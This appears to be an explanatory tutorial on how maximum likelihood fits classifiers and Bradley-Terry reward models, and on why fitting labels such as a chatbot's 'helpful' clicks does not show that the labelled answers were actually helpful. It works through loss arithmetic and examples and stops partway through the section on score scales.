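# Maximum likelihood training of classifiers and reward models: what fitting labels does and does not establish

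## What are labels, constructs and fitted models?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam, usually by computing a probability for each category. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers of language models use these scores to steer their systems toward responses that people prefer. They usually build both kinds of model from examples that somebody has already labeled, choosing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make those labels as probable as possible. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood, where "likelihood" means the probability that a model with given parameters assigns to the observed data.

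The recorded answers usually stand in for something else. A moderation team wants to find harmful comments and has a file of annotators' clicks. The developer of a chat assistant wants good responses and has a log of which ones users liked. Fitting uses only these records, so it is not obvious how much we can learn about harm or quality from a successful fit.

### Marks on an assistant's answers

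Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and puts two buttons under every answer, "helpful" and "not helpful". After a month it has 100,000 marked answers. Its engineers set 10,000 of these aside at random and fit a classifier to the other 90,000. For any question and answer, the fitted classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the person would press "helpful". When the engineers need a yes or no, they choose a cut-off, say 0.5.

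The 90,000 examples are the training set. The engineers kept back the other 10,000, the held-out set, because a model with enough parameters can memorize the marks in its training set and still predict new ones badly. If the classifier gets 85% of the 10,000 held-out marks right, the sampling error on that figure is under one percentage point. Whether 85% is impressive depends on the mix of marks. If four in five are "helpful", a rule that always predicts "helpful" scores 80%. The figure carries over to next month's answers only if the old and new examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption that Hardt and Recht (2021) spell out in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. The assumption fails to some degree if the company changes the assistant or a different group of people starts to use it.

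Everything so far concerns marks, but the company cares about helpfulness. Measurement theorists call helpfulness a construct, a property that nobody observes directly and that a procedure is meant to indicate. Hardt and Recht give the examples of physical temperature, measured with a thermometer, and mathematical ability, measured with an exam. In the running example, the procedure is a person pressing a button, and the press is the label, the recorded answer that the classifier learns to predict. The press is also a proxy, an observable quantity that the company uses in place of the construct. The company could have used other proxies, such as whether the person asked the same question again or came back the next day, and fitting those would have produced a different model.

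An answer's helpfulness, the mark it received and the number the classifier gives it are three different things. In ordinary speech people run them together, calling the classifier's output "the helpfulness score", but the fitting procedure uses only the marks and the numbers. If the same people had given the same marks for a different reason, such as liking the tone, the fitted parameters would have been the same. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes the equivalent problem in hiring. A computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth", so it cannot detect that an employer has undervalued some of the staff whose records it learns from.

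The construct may also be less definite than its name suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and treats these as different constructs. An engineer who wants to know whether the labels track helpfulness therefore has to decide which kind of helpfulness they mean, and collecting more labels will not settle that.

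### Two inferences

A user asks an assistant which form extends a tax deadline. The assistant replies promptly and courteously but names the wrong form. The user, who will not discover the error for weeks, presses "helpful". The classifier gives the answer a score of 0.92. That score predicts the user's label well and will raise the held-out accuracy that the engineers report, even though the answer was of no use to the user.

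Reading the 0.92 as a sign of helpfulness takes two inferences. The first is from the model to the label. Since the classifier's number is high, people would probably mark the answer "helpful". The second is from the label to the construct. Since people would mark the answer "helpful", it probably is. For the tax answer, the first inference is right and the second is wrong. The reverse can also happen. A company might pay tax advisers to check each answer before marking it, which would make the labels excellent, but then fit a classifier too crude to predict them.

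In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) distinguish observational validity from construct validity for economists who use language models to turn text into data. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know which newspaper articles express uncertainty about economic policy. The researcher writes a rubric that defines what counts and what doesn't, including edge cases, and then has a model apply it to the whole archive. Observational validity is the degree to which the procedure implements the rubric, and construct validity is whether the rubric captures the concept that the research question needs. Dell and Rambachan warn that the analogy is imperfect, but they compare the two to internal and external validity in experiments, where a study can be sound on its own terms and still fail to answer the broader question behind it.

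The terms fit the running example with one adjustment. Dell and Rambachan have in mind a written criterion that trained people apply carefully to a sample. They say explicitly that "ground truth" in such a sample means only the result of applying a well-specified definition with care. The company with the two buttons has no rubric. Its operational definition of helpfulness is "the user pressed the button", so observational validity is how well the classifier reproduces presses. If the company did write a rubric and hired annotators to follow it, some would misread it or get tired, and a classifier that matched their marks perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Agreement with the recorded marks would then differ slightly from agreement with the marks the rubric calls for.

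*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software that advises human decision-makers, divides building a predictive model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose something observable (the proxy) to represent the outcome they care about (the construct). In the prediction step, they fit a model to the proxy. Held-out data can test the prediction step but not the measurement step, because the data don't contain the construct. For the same reason, no algorithm can learn the measurement step from past records, so it rests on assumptions about how the proxy relates to the construct. According to the paper, every such system relies on these assumptions, often tacitly. A developer who hasn't considered measurement has in effect assumed that the label and the construct are the same.

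The Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, isolates the label-to-construct step. The test is to imagine an oracle that predicts the proxy perfectly and list the worries that remain. With an oracle for button presses, the company could predict every user's marks, but users would still mark the answer with the wrong tax form "helpful". More data, a bigger model and a better optimizer all bring the classifier closer to the oracle, but they don't remove any of the remaining worries.

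### Reward models and policies

A classifier of this kind matters more when its output shapes what the assistant says. Researchers then call the language model the policy and the model that scores its answers the reward model. In the simplest use, best-of-N sampling, the policy produces several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Developers can also use the reward model to train the policy. The policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the policy's starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version of this training, the labels are comparisons. An annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, a reward model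 learns to predict these picks, and the developers then train the policy to score well on the reward model.

Meta has built a system much like that of the company with the two buttons. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a response a heart (a "Love" reaction). In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a million responses to predict whether a response would receive a heart, using binary cross-entropy, the yes/no form of maximum likelihood. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they oversampled the positive cases until these made up a tenth of the training data. Most of the remaining labels record only that the user did not react. Meta then used the classifier as a reward model, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers, and the algorithm trained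 it on the one that scored best.

Han and colleagues say that they do not claim to optimize satisfaction itself and that the hearts are practical proxies for it. Their evidence for the two inferences is of unequal strength. For the step from model to label, they averaged the classifier's scores over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot, then compared these averages with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users used each version. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, and a correlation between averages does not show how well the classifier does on a single answer, but the result is strong evidence that the classifier can forecast which version will collect more hearts.

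Han and colleagues needed data beyond the hearts themselves to connect the label to the construct, user satisfaction. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of responses on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. An increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, after adjustment for several other measures of first-day activity. This is some evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction, but staying is itself a proxy for satisfaction, and people who take to a product quickly may both give more hearts and stay longer, regardless of how good any particular answer is. Han and colleagues also found a case where the label doesn't match the aim. Users seldom react warmly when the chatbot turns down a request, even when it is right to do so, and the classifier learned this correctly from the labels and gave some proper refusals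 low scores.

When the labels are comparisons, developers most commonly report how often a reward model picks the answer that people picked. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, gives this rate for two reward models, one public and one proprietary, on pairs of answers with available human choices.

| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
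| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, and with 195 pairs the public model's result on coding is barely above that. The figures exclude pairs that people judged a tie, so they describe the more clear-cut choices. They measure how well each model predicts people's labels, and they give someone choosing between these two reward models good reason to take the proprietary one. They don't show whether the people who compared two pieces of code picked the one that worked. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a related caution from studies of reward models, that high accuracy on familiar kinds of comparison need not produce a well-behaved policy. The same paper describes a move toward having strong language models make the judgments, which reduces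 the need for human annotators. This changes the source of the labels, but whether the labels reflect the construct still has to be established.

### Repaid loans and trustworthy applicants

How closely a label matches its construct varies widely between applications. A bank that wants to predict whether borrowers will repay can look up whether past borrowers did, so the label is nearly the same as the target. The bank must still decide how late a payment can be before it counts as a default. It also has no repayment records for applicants it turned away, a problem that Guerdan and colleagues discuss as "selective labels". Still, if the model predicts repayment well among people like those who received loans, the bank has most of what it wanted to know.

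Suppose the bank instead wants to know whether an applicant is trustworthy. Its data has no column for that, so it might use the repayment record. But some people default because they fall ill or lose a job, and an untrustworthy person with money may pay every instalment on time. The bank can use the same data and fitted model to predict default and to judge trustworthiness, but it makes a different claim in each case. Guerdan and colleagues can therefore list loan default as a proxy for "creditworthiness" without contradicting the observation that default is an unusually good label for predicting who will default.

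Employers face the same difficulty. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) considers a firm that wants personable sales staff but finds that quality hard to specify or measure, so it defines a good employee as the one with the highest predicted sales. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), a set of lecture slides, makes the data miner responsible for such choices and notes that the right target is often not obvious. According to Barocas and Selbst, US guidelines on employee selection say that an employer who screens for a trait such as honesty should show empirically that the screening procedure is related to the trait and that the trait is related to important parts of the job.

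The "helpful" button can fall at either end of this range, depending on what the company wants from it. If the company wants to forecast how many people will press "helpful" next month, the label is the target, and held-out accuracy directly measures how well the model predicts it. But companies mostly want answers that benefit people, and they can count only presses. The label is then a proxy for the target, as it is for the bank that asks about trustworthiness.

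Suppose the engineers report that the classifier fits very well. It predicts marks that were not in its training data, and its probabilities match how often people press the button. What have the engineers learned about how helpful the answers are, and what more would they need to know before relying on the classifier to choose answers?

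## How does maximum likelihood choose a classifier's parameters?

Even a classifier with two adjustable parameters has infinitely many possible settings, and different settings usually give different probabilities for the same answer. Maximum likelihood selects the setting that makes the recorded marks most probable. According to Stigler's *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2007), Joseph Louis Lagrange and Daniel Bernoulli used versions of this method in the eighteenth century, but neither gave a reasoned argument that the resulting estimates were good. Ronald Fisher named the method and developed much of its theory, and he presented it in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922).

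### From a list of marks to a loss

Take 100 of the marked answers from the company with the two buttons, and suppose that users marked 55 of them "helpful". The simplest model ignores what the answers contain and gives each one the same probability p of a "helpful" mark. If the marks are independent, the probability of getting exactly this list is

p⁵⁵ × (1 − p)⁴⁵

Read as a function of p, with the marks fixed, this is the likelihood. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the maximum in the same place:

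55 log p + 45 log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is 55/p − 45/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.55. Fisher worked through the same case with x successes in n trials and obtained x/n, the proportion in the sample. He also derived the standard error of the estimate, √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is about 0.05, so an estimate from 100 marks is accurate only to within several percentage points.

A useful classifier gives different answers different probabilities. Write y = 1 for a "helpful" mark and y = 0 for "not helpful", and let p now be the model's probability of "helpful" for one particular answer. That answer contributes y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. Machine learning software usually minimizes rather than maximizes, so engineers flip the sign and average over the examples. This gives binary cross-entropy, or log loss:

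loss = average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For any single answer, one of the two terms is zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the mark the user made. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The table compares log loss with squared error, (p − y)², another common choice.

| Probability given to the mark the user made | Log loss (nats) | Squared error |
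| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 |

The two losses differ most on confident mistakes. If a model gives "helpful" a probability of 0.01 and the user presses "helpful", the log loss is 4.61 nats, sixteen times the loss for a prediction of 0.75. Log loss grows without bound as the probability approaches zero, whereas squared error never exceeds 1. Under log loss, near-certain predictions therefore reduce the total loss only where the marks are nearly unanimous, because a few misclicks can add more loss than many correct predictions remove.

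### Fitting two parameters

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 answers contain a citation and 40 do not. Users marked 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 "helpful". The engineers set x = 1 for an answer with a citation and x = 0 for one without, and fit a logistic model:

z = b + wx

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The parameters are the intercept b and the weight w. The number z is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. The second formula converts z into a probability between 0 and 1.

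The software uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, to improve the parameters. The derivative of one answer's loss with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives the derivative of the loss with respect to z, which is p − y, the prediction minus the label. Since z = b + wx, the gradient is p − y for the intercept and (p − y)x for the weight.

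Training starts with b = w = 0, so every prediction is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The gradient for b is the average of p − y over the 100 answers, which is 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05. Only answers with citations count toward the gradient for w, which is (60 × 0.5 − 45)/100 = −0.15. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its gradient, so with a step size of 1, b becomes 0.05 and w becomes 0.15. The predictions are then 0.550 with a citation and 0.512 without, and the loss falls to 0.671. The software repeats the step until the gradients are close to zero.

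When the gradients are zero, the predictions for the 60 answers with citations add up to 45, the number of them marked "helpful", and the predictions for all 100 answers add up to 55. The fitted probabilities are therefore 45/60 = 0.75 with citations and 10/40 = 0.25 without. In log-odds, this gives an intercept of log(0.25/0.75) = −1.099 and a weight of 2.197. The average loss is 0.562 nats, against 0.688 for a model that predicts 0.55 for every answer. If a model made three confident mistakes, giving 0.01 instead of 0.75 to three answers with citations that users marked "helpful", its average loss would rise above 0.688.

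A weight of 2.197 means that the odds of a "helpful" mark are nine times as high for answers with citations (3 to 1) as for answers without them (1 to 3). It does not mean that adding a citation would have this effect, since the answers with citations may also be longer or respond to easier questions.

The log-likelihood of a logistic model is concave, so it has no lower local maxima where gradient descent could get stuck, but it can still lack a maximum. If users had marked all 60 answers with citations "helpful", increasing w would always have improved the fit. Reward models share this problem. The entry *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006) in the *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences* gives a different example, a mixture of two bell curves, where the likelihood becomes infinite as one curve narrows around a single observation.

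Developers train large neural networks with the same loss, but the network's output z replaces b + wx. The gradient for any parameter is p − y times the derivative of z with respect to that parameter, so the label still enters each update only through p − y. The loss is no longer convex, so training may stop at parameters that don't maximize the likelihood.

### Likelihood is not the probability that a model is right

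The fitted model makes the 100 marks about 290,000 times as probable as the constant model does. This ratio compares the probability of the marks under each model, not the probability that each model is true. Fisher proposed the word "likelihood" to prevent confusion between the two. *From evidence to understanding* (Hand, 2015) describes how Fisher himself, while still an undergraduate in 1912, called the maximizing values the "most probable" ones. He withdrew that wording in 1922.

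The likelihood gives the probability of the marks if the parameters are right. To get the probability that the parameters are right, given the marks, we need Bayes' theorem:

P(parameters | marks) ∝ P(marks | parameters) × P(parameters)

The last factor, the prior, is the probability of each setting before anyone saw the marks, so it can't be calculated from them. For a single proportion p, Thomas Bayes treated all values of p as equally probable beforehand. Fisher objected that this was arbitrary, because we could describe the same proportion by an angle θ, with sin θ = 2p − 1, and treating all values of θ as equally probable leads to different conclusions. Maximizing the likelihood gives the same proportion whether we use p or θ. Likewise, the engineers arrive at the same fitted model whether they work with probabilities or log-odds.

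Other values may fit almost as well as the best one. With 55 "helpful" marks in 100, p = 0.60 has about 60% of the likelihood of p = 0.55, so these marks don't rule out 0.60.

Bayesian statisticians reply that a prior can express a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Hand accepts this if people make a real effort to work out what they believe, but complains that they too often pick priors for mathematical convenience. Machine learning developers who penalize large squared weights are in effect using a prior too, a bell curve centered on zero. This can improve predictions when data are scarce, but the prior is over parameters that predict marks, so it adds no information about whether the marked answers were helpful.

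### Why log loss leads to the labels' probabilities

A different measure of error could have given probabilities other than 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the engineers had minimized the absolute difference between p and y. Three quarters of the answers with citations are marked "helpful", so the average error for those answers would be 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p, or 0.75 − 0.5p, which is smallest at p = 1. The model would then have predicted "helpful" with certainty for these answers, even though a quarter of them were marked "not helpful".

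Exaggeration of this kind worsens the expected log loss, because log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if the true distribution of outcomes has a better expected score than any other forecast. Early work on such rules aimed to keep human forecasters honest. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. In 1950 he proposed squared error, which is also strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea at least to I. J. Good. In a 1951 lecture, later collected as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), Good suggested a way to encourage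 people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory.

That connection explains why log loss works. Let q be the true probability that a user marks a given kind of answer "helpful", and let p be the model's prediction. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) = −[q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)]

D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

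H is the entropy of the marks, the loss that remains even for someone who knows q. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probability to the predicted one. Because log t never exceeds t − 1, and equals it only at t = 1, D is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The model's parameters do not affect H, so the expected loss is smallest at p = q.

Expected cross-entropy, averaged over all inputs, equals the conditional entropy of the labels given the inputs plus the average divergence. A model that minimizes it therefore gives the true probability of the label for each input. Waghmare and Ziegel state the corresponding theorem that, for every strictly proper rule, the expected score is at its minimum only if the predictions match the true conditional distribution of Y given X, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. Y is the recorded outcome, which for the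 company is a button press.

If the sample proportions in the citation example were the true probabilities, the constant model's loss of 0.688 would consist of 0.562 nats of entropy and 0.126 of divergence. No model whose only input is the presence of a citation could have an expected loss below 0.562. A model that reads the full text might have a lower loss, because the wording could make the marks more predictable and so lower their conditional entropy.

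This makes a loss hard to interpret on its own. If a classifier has a loss of 0.4 on coding questions and 0.6 on requests for poems, this may only be because users disagree more about poems. Gneiting and Raftery warn of the same problem in weather forecasting, where a better score in one place or season may reflect weather that is easier to predict rather than better forecasts. Losses are comparable when the models are evaluated on the same examples. Even then, Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, log loss and squared error both rank the perfect model best but can disagree on which of two flawed models is better.

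### When more data lead to the true probabilities

Expected loss is defined over the whole population of answers and marks, but the engineers have only a sample. An estimate is consistent if, as the sample grows, the probability that it falls within any given distance of the true value approaches one. We can expect maximum likelihood to be consistent because, for any fixed setting of the parameters, the average loss on a growing sample approaches the expected loss, so a setting that implies the wrong probabilities eventually has a higher average loss than the true setting.

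The *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences* sets out conditions under which this reasoning works. The basic theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the model family contains that distribution. It also assumes that the parameters are identified, meaning that different settings imply different distributions of the data. Under these assumptions, the probability that the true setting has a higher likelihood than any one rival approaches one as the number of examples grows. If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, the model is misspecified, and the fit generally approaches the family member with the smallest divergence from the true distribution.

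That is not quite enough, because the true parameters must have a higher likelihood than infinitely many alternatives at once. Abraham Wald completed the argument by requiring the set of possible parameters to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and limiting how wildly the log-likelihood can behave. Harald Cramér instead assumed smoothness and proved the weaker result that some point with zero gradient converges to the true parameters, though that point need not be the maximum. The distinction hardly matters for a logistic model with identified parameters, since concavity allows at most one such point.

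Identification fails easily, for example when two features always occur together. Suppose answers were long exactly when they had a citation. A model with separate weights for citations and length would fit the marks equally well with weights of 2.197 and 0, 0 and 2.197, or 1 and 1.197. More data of this kind would not separate the two weights, although the predicted probabilities could still converge to the true ones. *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions* (Redner, 1981) extended Wald's results, with applications to clustering where the number of clusters is unknown.

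Consistency can also fail if the number of parameters grows with the data. Stigler describes an example that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. A researcher measures each of n quantities twice, with the same error variance, and estimates a separate mean for each quantity. As n grows, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance converges to half the true value. A company that fitted a separate generosity parameter for each user, with only two or three marks from each, would risk a similar error.

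Fisher thought every practical statistician must frequently ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" For the company, the population is similar users pressing buttons under similar answers. If all the conditions hold and the sample grows without limit, the classifier's output converges to the probability that such a user presses "helpful".

### Two worlds with the same marks

The company's log could be identical in two worlds, with the same 100 answers, the same citations, and the same button presses from the same users. In world A, users are always right about whether an answer helped them. In world B, most of the cited pages don't support the answers that cite them, but users rarely open the links. Most of the answers without citations are correct, but users distrust them because they name no source.

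| Answers | Marked "helpful" in both worlds | Really helpful in world A | Really helpful in world B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 with a citation | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| 40 without | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The likelihood of a parameter setting is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the 100 recorded marks. Each probability depends on the parameters, the input and the mark, but not on whether the answer was really helpful, so every setting of b and w has the same likelihood in both worlds. The gradients are also the same, since they contain only p − y and x, so training follows the same path and ends at b = −1.099 and w = 2.197. The fitted classifier ranks answers with citations above those without, which is correct in world A and wrong in world B. If the held-out marks are also the same in both worlds, so is the classifier's accuracy on them.

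Ten million more marks would not help distinguish the two worlds, because every possible data set is equally probable in both as long as inputs and marks have the same joint distribution. The problem is not specific to maximum likelihood, since it applies to any loss function, any architecture and any test of fit that uses only inputs and marks. A Bayesian who starts out thinking world A is four times as probable as world B will still think so after ten million marks, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

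Fisher used a similar case to argue against the Bayesian methods of his day. He imagined dividing a hypothesis X into two versions, X₁ and X₂, under which the observed result would occur equally often. He argued that this irrelevant distinction should not change the conclusions. The difference between worlds A and B is likewise irrelevant to someone who wants to know how marks arise, but it is crucial to the company, which wants to know which answers help people.

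People who press "helpful" may well have usually been helped, which would make world B unlikely, but this is an assumption the engineers make about users and doesn't come from the log. A model that read the whole answer, instead of just checking for a citation, couldn't tell the two worlds apart either, because the full text is the same in both. The worlds differ in what the cited pages contain, so the engineers could tell them apart if they gave the model those pages as an extra input. They still couldn't separate worlds that differ only in something outside the enlarged record, such as whether the user's problem went away.

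The marks alone don't determine what share of answers is helpful, but the engineers can infer it if they add a suitable assumption about how marks depend on helpfulness. Suppose users press "helpful" on 90% of helpful answers and 20% of unhelpful ones, with or without a citation. If a share h of a group of answers is helpful, the expected share of "helpful" marks is 0.9h + 0.2(1 − h), or 0.2 + 0.7h. Treating the fitted probabilities as exact and solving for h gives 0.79 for answers with citations and 0.07 for those without. If the engineers assume instead that users never err, they get world A's figures, 0.75 and 0.25. If they assume that users respond only to the citation, the marks carry no information about h.

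The marks can sometimes show that such an assumption is wrong. If the assumed rates are 90% and 20%, the long-run share of "helpful" marks in any group of answers must be between 20% and 90%, so a steady 97% on some topic would rule the assumption out. But shares of 75% and 25% fit both the assumption and world B, so the engineers need some basis other than the marks for assuming 90% and 20%.

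## How does a reward model turn comparisons into scores?

An annotator who compares two answers to the same prompt records only which one they prefer, so a log of comparisons contains no scores. To get scores, developers assume that the probability of a person picking one answer over the other depends on the two answers' scores in a particular way. They then choose the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

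### From chess players to chatbots

The assumption dates from the 1920s. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone supposed that anything a person judges makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever of two things makes the stronger impression at the time. In his version, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes, the variation follows a bell curve. At about the same time the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players. He gave each player a positive number s, the "playing strength", and assumed that

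P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A player with three times an opponent's strength therefore wins three games in four. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula independently in 1952, and statisticians now call it the Bradley-Terry model.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive the model. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Thurstone's picture leads to the same formula if the impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, instead of the usual symmetrical one.

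In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) apply this last derivation to people who label chatbot answers. They assume each answer has a fixed true value for its prompt. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal error, and always picks the answer that seems better to them. If the difference between an annotator's errors on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick a given answer follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The same formula holds if one person's judgments vary randomly, so an 80% preference doesn't necessarily mean that a fifth of people consistently prefer the other answer.

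In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used the model to train AI systems on human judgments. People watched two short clips of a system's behavior and said which they preferred. A network assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the difference between the two clips' total rewards determined the predicted probability that a person would prefer each one, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings is used to predict who will win. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the same kind of reward model to comparisons of written answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

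### The loss for one comparison

Let r = log s be an item's score. Substituting this into Zermelo's formula and dividing the top and bottom by e^(rᵢ) gives

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

This is the logistic formula of the previous section, with the score difference in place of z. The difference in scores is therefore the log-odds of a preference. If σ stands for the logistic function, the negative log-likelihood of one recorded pick is

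loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and developers average it over all the comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, show how to write the model as an ordinary logistic regression. For a comparison of A with B, the input is +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for every other item, and the weights are the scores. The regression has no intercept, so swapping A and B turns a prediction of 0.8 into 0.2.

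An intercept would help if annotators tended to pick the answer they saw first. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes the equivalent term for taste tests, where people may favor the first sample, and for home advantage in sport.

The gradient is again the prediction minus the label. If p is the probability the model gave to the recorded pick, one step of gradient descent raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount, which is proportional to 1 − p. Each score moves by 0.1 times the step size if p is 0.9, and by 0.8 times the step size if p is 0.2.

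A reward model computes scores with a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training chat models, describes the standard design. Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts its internal representation of the text's last token into a single number, the score. They run the network once on the prompt with the chosen answer and once with the rejected answer, take the difference between the two scores, and apply the loss above.

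Annotators can often report more than which answer they prefer. In the 2017 experiments, they could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and left out the pairs that annotators couldn't compare. Many annotation tools also ask how much better the chosen answer is, but according to Lambert, developers usually discard this rating. For Llama 2, Meta used it to subtract a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that a strong preference needed a larger gap to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

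### A, B and C

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and B to a third answer, C, in 60 of 100. Nobody has compared A with C. The likelihood is highest when the predicted probabilities equal these proportions, so the score gaps are

r_A − r_B = log(80/20) = 1.386

r_B − r_C = log(60/40) = 0.405

Adding the two score gaps gives a gap of 1.792 between A and C, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C with probability σ(1.792) = 0.857, or 85.7% of the time. The calculation is simpler with odds, which multiply along the chain. Multiplying 4 to 1 by 3 to 2 gives 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this multiplication rule by itself leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

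The perfect fit to the two observed proportions is no evidence for the model, because two score gaps can reproduce any two proportions strictly between 0 and 1. The prediction for A against C does test the model. With only 100 comparisons behind each gap, sampling error gives this prediction a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 92%. If annotators preferred A to C in 80 of 100 new comparisons, that would be compatible with the model. If they preferred A in only 70, the discrepancy would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that one set of scores can't describe all three pairs.

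Software would still return scores in that case. Refitted to all 300 comparisons, the model predicts that A beats B 73.6% of the time (80% observed), B beats C 53.6% (60% observed) and A beats C 76.4% (70% observed). All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number (150 for A, 80 for B and 70 for C). Butler and Whelan note that the maximum likelihood equations always require this, much as the fitted probabilities in the citation example had to add up to the number of "helpful" marks.

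Thurstone's bell-curve model predicts that A beats C 86.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for Bradley-Terry, and it would take more than 10,000 comparisons to tell the two apart. Hamilton and colleagues say that the models usually fit about equally well. Their predictions diverge when preferences are lopsided. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that C beats A about once in 10,000 comparisons and Thurstone's model predicts about once in 600,000, but few datasets could show which is closer.

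### Where zero is, and how long a unit is

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the probabilities either. Even unlimited comparisons would identify only the gaps between the scores of A, B and C, so statisticians set the overall level by convention. If B's score is fixed at 0, A's is 1.386 and C's is −0.405. If the three scores must sum to 0, they are 1.059 for A, −0.327 for B and −0.732 for C. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend the second convention because it gives the smallest total variance. Under the first, a badly chosen reference item can add its uncertainty to all the other scores.

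Annotators nearly always compare answers to the same prompt, and such comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences between them, and the constant can differ for each prompt. Suppose two answers to a tax question score 2.0 and 0.6, and two poems written for another prompt score −1.0 and −2.4. The gap is 1.4 in both cases. Adding 3 to both poems' scores would make them equal to the tax answers' scores without changing the likelihood of the data, so the original scores are not evidence that the poems are worse.

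Passing a score of 2.0 through the logistic function gives 0.88. This is the probability that people would prefer the answer to a hypothetical one with a score of zero, not the probability that the answer is good, and the zero point is arbitrary. The gap between two scores doesn't measure how good the answers are either, since two dangerous answers can have the same gap as two excellent ones.

The unit of the score comes from the assumed noise. Suppose the answers have true values q, and annotators' errors have a scale b. Then

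P(i beats j) = σ((qᵢ − qⱼ)/b)

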